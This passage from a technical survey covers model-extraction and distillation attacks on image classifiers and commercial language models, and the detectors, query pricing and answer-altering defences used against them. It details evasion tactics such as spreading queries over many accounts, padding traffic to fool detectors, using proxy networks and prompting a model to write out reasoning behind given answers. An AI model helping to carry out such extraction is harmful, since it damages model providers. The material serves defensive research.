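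Unusual inputs are hard to recognise without penalising customers. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave 59% of completely random images a top score above 90%, so a threshold at that level would have let most of them through. Shafran and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to make the classifier less confident, after which almost no random images passed. But 15.9% of genuine test images also failed, and the target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. Lowering the threshold to 75% raised accuracy to 91.4%. They present the mechanism as a way to evaluate attacks, not as a defence.

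### Testing a defence that drops the assumption

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present a defence that doesn't try to recognise unusual inputs. They argue that providers now train models on large amounts of varied public data, so attackers may well have similar data.

The provider replaces the target with a new model d. During training, a simulated student tries to copy d using altered versions of the provider's training images, for example with different cropping or colours. The provider adjusts d to minimise:

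L(target, d) on the original images − λ × L(student, d) on the altered images

L measures how much two models' answers differ, and λ sets the weight on hindering the student. The first term keeps d accurate for customers, and the second rewards answers that the student fails to reproduce. The provider trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their scores.

Cheng and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10 with three attacks:

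| Attack | Student accuracy without defence | Student accuracy with MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, scores, 20 million queries | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| Generated images, labels, 8 million queries | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 54.9% |

The defended model was slightly more accurate than the original (95.5% versus 94.9%), probably because it averaged three models. The defence was least effective against the attacker who used only labels.

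Two of the three attacks used generated images, so they didn't test the assumption that MISLEADER was meant to drop. For Knockoff Nets, Cheng and colleagues describe the attacker's images as similar to the training data but don't name the dataset. They report no test in which the attacker had part of the target's training set or other images known to come from the same source.

An attacker with 25,000 new CIFAR-10 images would probably do much better. The defended model labels about 95% of new images correctly, so the attacker could discard its scores and train on the mostly correct labels alone. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, a student trained on half of the training set reached about 92% accuracy, and training on the target's scores was no longer better than training on correct labels.

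To stop this attacker by altering answers, a provider would have to give wrong labels to ordinary-looking inputs, so customers would get wrong labels too. A small number of wrong labels isn't enough. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of the target's labels, and in most cases the student lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

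## Detecting and pricing extraction queries

A provider can limit the query budget Q instead of altering its answers, either by spotting and blocking users who seem to be copying the model or by making their queries more expensive. Both approaches depend on telling an attacker's queries from an ordinary customer's.

### Looking for artificial queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed a detector for image classifiers that doesn't judge any query on its own. It looks at the distances between one customer's queries, calculated from the differences between their pixels. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the researchers expected the images of an ordinary customer to behave similarly. PRADA handles each new query in four steps:

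1. The target model classifies the image, say as a "7".
2. PRADA measures how far the image is from each "7" it has stored for the same customer, and records the smallest distance.
3. If that distance is above a threshold for the class, PRADA stores the image for later comparisons. The threshold is the average of the smallest distances among the stored images minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down. Near-duplicates therefore take up no storage.
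4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 if the rest fit a normal distribution. If W falls below a limit δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

An attacker with few real images has to make more, which leaves a detectable pattern in the queries. An attack that Papernot and others published in 2017 starts from a small set of real images and changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the student's confidence in its answer. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.1 puts the new image at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original. A histogram of these distances for thousands of such images has a spike at 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

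Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They used Papernot's attack, the line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and two attacks of their own. The first of their own attacks pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class, and the second changes the image's colours at random. The table shows how many queries each attacker made before PRADA raised the alarm.

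| Target and limit δ | False alarms | Line search | Papernot | Random class | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to artificial images. The first 100 queries for digits and the first 430 for traffic signs were real images, which PRADA let through. By then the random-class attacker had a digit classifier that scored 82.9% for agreement with the target. The full 102,400 queries would have raised this to 97.9%, so the attacker had got most of the benefit before the alarm.

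The 0.1% in the last row excludes one type of honest customer, a simulated self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Its images are very close together within a sequence and far apart between sequences, so their distances don't form a bell curve either. At δ = 0.94, the car set off many false alarms. At 0.87 it set off none, but PRADA missed the random-class attack, whose larger changes happened to produce distances like those between real traffic signs.

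An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten dummies for every useful query. Papernot's attack on the digit classifier would need 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. At $0.001 a query, the bill would rise from $1.60 to about $16. The estimate is a lower bound because the researchers only calculated the distances the dummies would need. They didn't make the images for the estimate, and their simple attempts to make some failed.

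An attacker with plenty of real images doesn't need dummy ones. *D-ADD* simulated Knockoff Nets by sending CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and found that PRADA was insensitive to the attack. The photographs all came from one collection, so the distances between them were natural. *D-ADD* also considers PRADA unsuitable against attacks that use generated images, such as Truong and colleagues', so even artificial queries don't always reveal an attacker.

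SEAT, which Zhang and others proposed in 2021, is another way to look for similar queries. According to Zhao and colleagues, the provider trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, to recognise similarities typical of extraction queries. The training includes adversarial examples so that small deliberate changes don't hide the resemblance between two images. Like PRADA, SEAT works only if the attacker's queries resemble one another in an unusual way.

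### Detection in language-model traffic

Prompts don't have pixels to compare, and detectors built for images transfer badly to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) shows that neither PRADA's original method nor SEAT could distinguish attackers from honest users when applied to text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%.

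Their own detector compares a whole batch of prompts with earlier honest traffic. A public language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that prompts on related subjects end up close together. The detector then takes a window of 1,500 incoming prompts and a reference batch of the same size, and computes a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

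MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity of two prompts is near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. MMD² is the average similarity within the window plus the average within the reference, minus twice the average between the two. If the window and the reference come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages might be 0.40, and MMD² is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0. If the window instead contains many prompts on one medical topic, its internal similarity might be 0.60 and its similarity to the reference 0.35, so MMD² is 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.30.

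The provider compares many pairs of honest batches and sets the threshold for suspicion at the value that 95% of these comparisons fall below, so it needs no examples of attacks. The detector averages each window's score over 20 reference batches, which makes the score steadier than a single comparison and probably explains why false alarms were much rarer than 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack prompts with honest ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. They varied the attacker's share of the window:

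| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector needs a lot of traffic to work. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 93.6% of windows in which 10% of the prompts came from attackers when each window held 1,500 prompts, but only 4.8% when each held 100.

Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who copied a film-review classifier and chose prompts that looked more like those of honest users. With a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% of windows, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. They don't claim that this result covers stronger attackers, who might rephrase their prompts or choose from a larger pool.

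A more basic weakness is that the detector assumes its reference traffic is honest. If an extraction attempt was already under way when the provider collected that traffic, the detector learns to treat the attack prompts as normal. Replacing 1% of the reference with attack prompts reduced detection at a 5% share from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% replaced, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because traffic without an attacker now looked unusual.

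The tests also made honest traffic fairly uniform. The honest windows came from the same source as the reference, often a dataset for a single task, such as film reviews or news articles. A law firm that sends nothing but contracts to a general-purpose model would differ from average traffic just as an attacker does, and the 0.3% figure says little about how often the detector would flag it. (A later benchmark, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tests MMD, PRADA and SEAT on matched batches of queries.)

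### An attacker with many accounts

PRADA examines each customer separately. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat it by distributing the queries among enough accounts, and this applies to any limit on individual accounts. If a provider blocks an account after T queries and the attacker holds n accounts, then the limit on the attack is:

Q ≤ n × T

Suppose T is 5,000. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues with CINIC-10 images, 5,000 queries produced a student model with 82.2% accuracy, and 45,000 produced one with 89.4%. An attacker needs one account for the first result and nine for the second. If each account costs $10 to set up, the eight extra accounts add $80 to the cost of the attack. The claim that the defence "stops extraction after 5,000 queries" is therefore true only if the threat model limits the attacker to one account (n = 1). In reported campaigns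 against language models, the operators have used networks of accounts.

The provider can lower T, but honest customers who use the service heavily will then also hit the limit. It can also make n harder to increase, for example by verifying identities. PRADA runs no test until it has recorded more than 100 distances, so an attacker who abandons each account after 100 queries would never trigger it. Collecting 50,000 answers this way would take 500 accounts.

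The MMD detector can avoid this problem by pooling all customers' traffic, since a window can mix prompts from many accounts. But pooling dilutes the attack. If a service receives 10 million prompts a day and an attacker sends 50,000 of them, the attacker's share is 0.5%, a tenth of the lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested. At that rate the attacker could collect a million answers in 20 days. Even if an alarm went off, it would identify a suspicious window but not the accounts responsible.

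Between these extremes, the provider can pool accounts that seem related, for instance because they share a payment card or network address. The detector would then analyse most of the attack's queries together. This works only if the attacker fails to hide the connection, so the verdict on the detector depends on a separate system that links accounts.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, most alarms can be false, because nearly all customers of a large service are honest. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 100 attackers, and each account fills one window a month. A detector that catches every attacker and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest accounts would flag 100 attackers and 3,000 honest accounts a month, so only about 3% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would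 have to be 0.01%.

If each month's result were independent, an honest account would have a 3.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, or about 35,000 customers in total. In practice, the same unusual customers, such as the law firm, would probably trigger alarms repeatedly.

Published false-alarm rates are hard to convert into numbers of customers wrongly flagged because studies count different things. Juuti and colleagues divided each honest customer's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted the chunks with an alarm. PRADA's rate of 0.6% on traffic signs at δ = 0.90 therefore means an average of 0.7 alarms per customer. Liu and colleagues tested 50 honest windows for each of 14 pairings and ran the test three times, for a total of 2,100 windows and about six false alarms. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would have required tens of thousands of windows.

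The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the customer, or returning the second or third most likely class to mislead the attacker. An honest customer would notice being blocked and could complain, but might act on deliberately wrong answers without finding out. If a person reviews each alarm first, the service in the example has to pay for 31 reviews to find one attacker.

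### Charging in computing time

A provider that can't reliably identify attackers can give suspicious customers a milder penalty than it would give known attackers. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and others proposed making customers solve a puzzle before they receive an answer. The puzzle is harder for customers whose queries have revealed more about the model.

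To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider splits its training data into many parts and trains a separate model on each. Each model then classifies the query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data, and the estimate is low. If they are split, the estimate is high. This measure comes from differential privacy, and it tends to be higher for unrelated images, such as a photograph of a bird sent to a digit classifier.

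The provider adds up the costs of each account's queries and subtracts the total expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. The larger the difference, the harder the puzzle the customer must solve. The customer has to find a piece of text that, when combined with one from the provider and hashed, gives a result starting with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The provider can check a solution by computing a single hash.

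Dziedzic and colleagues measured the effect on several attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first row represents an ordinary customer, and its last column shows how good a student model that customer could have trained on the answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with CIFAR-10 images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
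| Attacker with CIFAR-10 images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The paper reports that puzzles slow ordinary customers by up to 2 times and attackers by up to 100 times. Its detailed results vary more, with puzzles slowing attackers who used unrelated or generated images by between 5 and 289 times across three datasets.

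The attacker in the second row trained the best student and waited only 31 seconds longer. This attacker also trained on another 8,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images without sending them as queries. The defence could hardly have caught this attack, because the researchers define an ordinary customer as someone who sends random images of the right kind, and this attacker does the same. Proof of work therefore deters attackers with a small data budget D. It also penalises honest customers whose images are unusual, although they still get correct answers.

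The puzzles delay the attacker with CIFAR-100 images by a long time, 24 hours, but may not cost much. If they keep one processor core busy and a core costs $0.05 an hour, they add about $1.20. The attacker could also solve many puzzles at once on several machines. The provider can make the puzzles harder, but must keep them tolerable for honest customers with slow computers.

Multiple accounts weaken this defence too, because puzzle difficulty depends on each account's total. Dziedzic and colleagues set the time for a puzzle at 1.0075^x, where x is the account's excess cost. An excess of 1,000 gives a puzzle that takes about 1,758 units of time. If the attacker spreads the same excess over ten accounts, each account has an excess of 100 and its puzzle takes about 2.1 units. They suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, so that splitting queries across accounts would not reduce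 the work, but they left building and testing this to future work.

### A theoretical limit on detection

Attackers have got past each of these detectors, but a better one might still stop them. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether any detector that analyses queries could come with a mathematical guarantee. He requires such a defence to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches attackers and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

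A defence with both properties would be valuable for models that are hard to learn from ordinary examples, because an attacker could escape detection only by sending queries like a customer's, and these wouldn't be enough to copy the model. If ordinary examples are enough, as they were for the CIFAR-10 attacker above, even a perfect detector of unusual queries offers no protection.

Karchmer proves that no efficient defence can have both properties for the broad class of models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. Here "moderate" means that the tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, and "efficient" puts the same kind of limit on the defence's computing time. The proof describes attacks whose queries pass as honest ones but still let the attacker reconstruct the model. The attacks build on covert learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced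 in 2021. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works or adjust the queries in response to the answers.

The result rests on an unproven assumption about learning parity with noise. In this problem, someone secretly picks certain positions in a string of bits. For many random strings, they reveal whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. The task is to find the positions. If every answer were correct, solving linear equations would be enough. With errors, nobody knows a fast method, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the belief that none exists. Karchmer assumes a strong version of this, which also rules out many methods too slow to count as efficient. Under that assumption, a detector can't have the guarantee he describes.

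Detectors may still be useful despite the theorem, which shows that a clever enough attack exists, because a provider may mostly face attackers who use simpler ones. The theorem applies to moderate-sized decision trees, so it doesn't establish how many queries the covert attack would need against a commercial image classifier or language model. Karchmer extends the covert learning technique to more input distributions, but only ones where each feature varies independently of the others, unlike the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. The extension also applies only to models that depend on very few of their inputs.

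The theorem applies only to defences that rely on the distribution of a customer's queries. A provider can also look at who pays for an account, where its traffic comes from and which other accounts it resembles. It can cap the total number of queries from customers it hasn't verified, however ordinary the queries look, so an attacker with perfectly disguised queries would still need enough accounts to send them.

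## Imitation of commercial language models, 2023 to 2026

To imitate a commercial language model, an attacker needs only to send prompts and collect the text that comes back, as any customer can. In early 2023 this seemed a cheap way to match the best models, but a few months later it no longer seemed likely to work. By 2025, researchers were training small models on a stronger model's reasoning traces and getting large gains in mathematics. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of imitating American models with millions of queries.

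### Copying the style of ChatGPT

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model, on the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had text-davinci-003 write similar ones, which produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Training took three hours and cost under $100.

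Five of the authors then compared the student's answers with the target's without knowing which was which. They preferred the student 90 times and the target 89 times.

Alpaca also shows that an attacker with a small data budget D can use queries to enlarge it when the target is a language model, because the model can write prompts as well as answer them. An attacker who is short of bird photographs can't get more by querying a bird classifier.

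Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such students had caught up with their targets. They fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. For broad imitation of ChatGPT, they used about 87,000 examples that users had posted online or other researchers had collected. They sent no queries of their own for this dataset (Q = 0), so no query limit or detector could have stopped them.

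Crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the student models were no better than the base models and sometimes worse, and more imitation data didn't help.

The students had learned to copy style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the student trained on the most data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. One student explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the method completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The Alpaca comparison also relied on people's preferences, so its near-tie is weak evidence that the student was as capable as its target.

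Imitation worked better when it was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT sample questions from a set of ten and had it generate 6,000 more with short answers, in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows scores on that test, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad imitation | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
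| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between its base model and ChatGPT. Some of the gain may come from answer format, because the test counts only exact matches and the 6,000 examples taught the student to answer in a few words. Format could also explain part of the loss after broad imitation, which taught the student to write at length.

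Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take imitation data on roughly the scale of pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text that gives a model most of its knowledge. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They therefore considered imitation a moderate concern for companies, and thought those with a large lead in base models were well protected. They also named methods they hadn't tried, such as choosing better prompts or using the target model to judge the student model's own attempts.

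### Training on reasoning traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so this was not an attack, and nothing outside the company limited the query budget Q or the data budget D.

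The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
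| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (the target) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points in the mathematics competition but was far behind it in science and programming. The largest came within about ten points of R1 on all three tests.

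The "reinforcement learning only" row tests whether a good base model could have learned to reason just as well without a target. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward, such as a correct answer. After more than 10,000 steps of this training, a Qwen model of the same size solved 47.0% of the competition problems, while the distilled Qwen model, which had no reinforcement learning of its own, solved 72.6%.

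In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and sent each to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned a reasoning trace along with the solution. They discarded failed calls and badly formatted questions, then any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the remaining 24,496, they took 384 directly from sources they considered high-quality and sampled the rest across subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

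The student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8 before fine-tuning, while Gemini solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the student's score to 17 by extending its reasoning. When the student was about to stop, they suppressed the stop and added the word "Wait", which often made it recheck its work. An attacker can do this on their own computers without querying Gemini again.

s1 used a budget of about 59,000 queries, although its final student was trained on only 1,000 of the answers. Under the same test conditions, a student trained on the chosen 1,000 examples solved 15 AIME problems and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. Other selections of 1,000 gave worse results, with 11 problems solved after training on a random selection and 8 after training on examples spread evenly over subjects. Finding the questions that the Qwen models could already answer doesn't require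 the target, so filtering them out first would have roughly halved the number of queries. But the selection also favoured long traces, and their length is known only after querying the target, so a strict cap of 1,000 queries would have ruled out the method as published.

### Why the later students did better

Several things changed between 2023 and 2025, and the experiments separate them only partly.

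The base models were also stronger, which matters a great deal. Among DeepSeek's students, all trained on the same 800,000 samples, AIME scores rose from 28.9% to 72.6% as the Qwen base grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues had seen the same tendency with the weaker models of 2023. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student had already learned to reason in pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Gudibande and colleagues took a similar view of fine-tuning, as a light way of getting a model to use what it already knows. If both are right, their results are compatible, because a student can't learn ChatGPT's knowledge of the world from a modest number of conversations but can learn to apply mathematics it has already absorbed. Neither group tested this by training a model from 2023, such as LLaMA 13B, on reasoning traces from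 2025.

The tasks were also narrower. Gudibande and colleagues tested the effect of this directly on Natural Questions, where training on 6,000 relevant examples improved performance and training on 87,000 miscellaneous ones reduced it. The s1 student trained mostly on mathematics and science problems and was tested on the same subjects. The smallest R1 student learned from a much larger dataset, but its weak science and programming scores suggest that it was also a specialist.

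The effect of the third difference, the visible trace, is the hardest to judge. Isolating it would require training two identical students on the same questions, one with the traces and one with only the final answers. The data comparisons in *s1* vary which examples the student sees, but all of them include the traces. Two other details suggest that the traces matter. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the set of 1,000 were correct, which would make it a poor dataset for learning answers alone. When Muennighoff and colleagues later repeated the training with R1's traces and answers to the same 1,000 questions, the new student was significantly better. However, more of R1's answers were correct (63.0%), so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the traces either.

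It is also unclear how much the number of examples matters. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student, trained on 800 times as many examples, beat the s1 student by 16 points on AIME, even when s1 used the "Wait" trick. But the two students also had different target models, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could be enough to match the R1 student.

Withholding the trace should protect a model well if imitation succeeds mainly because of the trace. If it succeeds mainly because the base model is already strong, attackers may need so few examples that a provider would struggle to stop them from collecting enough.

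### The campaigns that providers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude to improve their own models, a use its terms of service forbid. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
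|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The overall average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, but this varies between campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

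The accounts came largely from commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and replace any account Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of that network's accounts are among the 24,000.

Other providers reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's total. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

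In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

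The advisory also lists the models that each company allegedly used. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also alleges that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year to develop its models' reasoning.

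### The campaigns as threat models

These reports describe attackers with far larger budgets than the ones in most experiments:

| Case | Query budget Q | Data budget D | Answers available through P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Enough for 52,000 examples, under $500 | 175 examples, which the target expanded | Text |
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad imitation | 0 | About 87,000 examples with answers attached | Text |
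| s1 | About 59,000 | 59,029 questions | Text and full reasoning trace |
| Campaigns against Claude | Over 16 million | Not reported | Text, tool use, grades, reasoning written on request |

DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's report, made two and a half times as many queries as s1. The comparison is rough, because an exchange in a coding task may be only one step of a longer job, while each s1 query produced a complete solution.

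Even a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have allowed a total of 24 million, more than Anthropic observed. Looking for connections between accounts is more promising. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic in coordinated bursts, and it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open.

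The size of D is unknown because neither Anthropic nor the agencies report how many of the prompts were distinct. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, which suggests that Q may have been much larger than the number of different tasks. It also says that some developers had Claude generate tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, so the target was supplying the attacker's data, as with Alpaca.

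The campaigns differ most from simple imitation in how they use the interface. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind it. An attacker can use such prompts to get something like a reasoning trace from an API that doesn't return one, although the result may not match how the model arrived at its answer.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student improves its own attempts instead of copying the target's text. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues said that a method of this kind might change their conclusion. Defences that only make the target's reasoning harder to learn from do not cover this method, because the attacker needs only the grade.

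P also depends on the route the requests take. The agencies describe requests sent through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that bundle several providers' models, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider removes an option from its own API but a cloud platform still offers it, an attacker with access to that platform can still use it.

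These attackers also adapted. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies report that attackers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and use systems that check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Yet the agencies also recommend altering the answers. According to Help Net Security, their suggestions include limiting the depth of the reasoning, making the style inconsistent, and moving suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. A provider would learn little from testing such measures only against a student model that does not adapt.

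### How much the students gained

The reports give numbers of queries and accounts, but no figures for how much the accused companies' models improved. Anthropic writes that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence about the query budget Q, but the number of queries is a poor guide to what a student learned. The s1 student gained almost as much from 1,000 examples as from 59,000, and the students of 2023 did not become more accurate when trained on more conversations.

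Measuring the gain would require a comparison like the one Shafran and colleagues recommend, with a second student trained without the target's answers. Only the accused companies have the data to run it. The attribution is also difficult for outsiders to check because the underlying records are private. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs, and that industry partners confirmed the attribution in some cases. Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion, since it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

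In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so the claim as written can't be right for the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using that model required no API access.

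The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. The fees alone would hardly change the figure, since a billion tokens cost $15,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. Any large saving would come from work DeepSeek didn't have to do itself, such as producing reasoning examples of similar quality, and that is much harder to price.

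In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but say that they didn't deliberately include OpenAI's output in the final phase of pre-training. This account and Anthropic's accusation could both be true, because the account concerns pre-training and OpenAI, whereas the prompts Anthropic describes went to Claude and would be most useful for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come later.

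Guo and colleagues also offer evidence that a model can learn to reason without a target model to imitate. They trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because its base model's training data might have included other models' reasoning from the web, they repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. The experiment makes it more plausible that DeepSeek could have developed R1's reasoning largely on its own, but it can't rule out that the company also used American models to speed up the work.

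## Antidistillation sampling under changing threat models

A language-model provider that wants to falsify its answers usually has to falsify text, because most interfaces return little else. In 2025, Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the target model picks each token so that customers still get mostly correct answers but a student model trained on them learns less. Other groups have since tested it against attackers who clean the answers, ask again, favour the most useful answers or continue training afterwards. Two of these groups used the same models as the original test, so their verdicts differ from the original almost entirely because the attacker changed.

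### How the defence picks tokens

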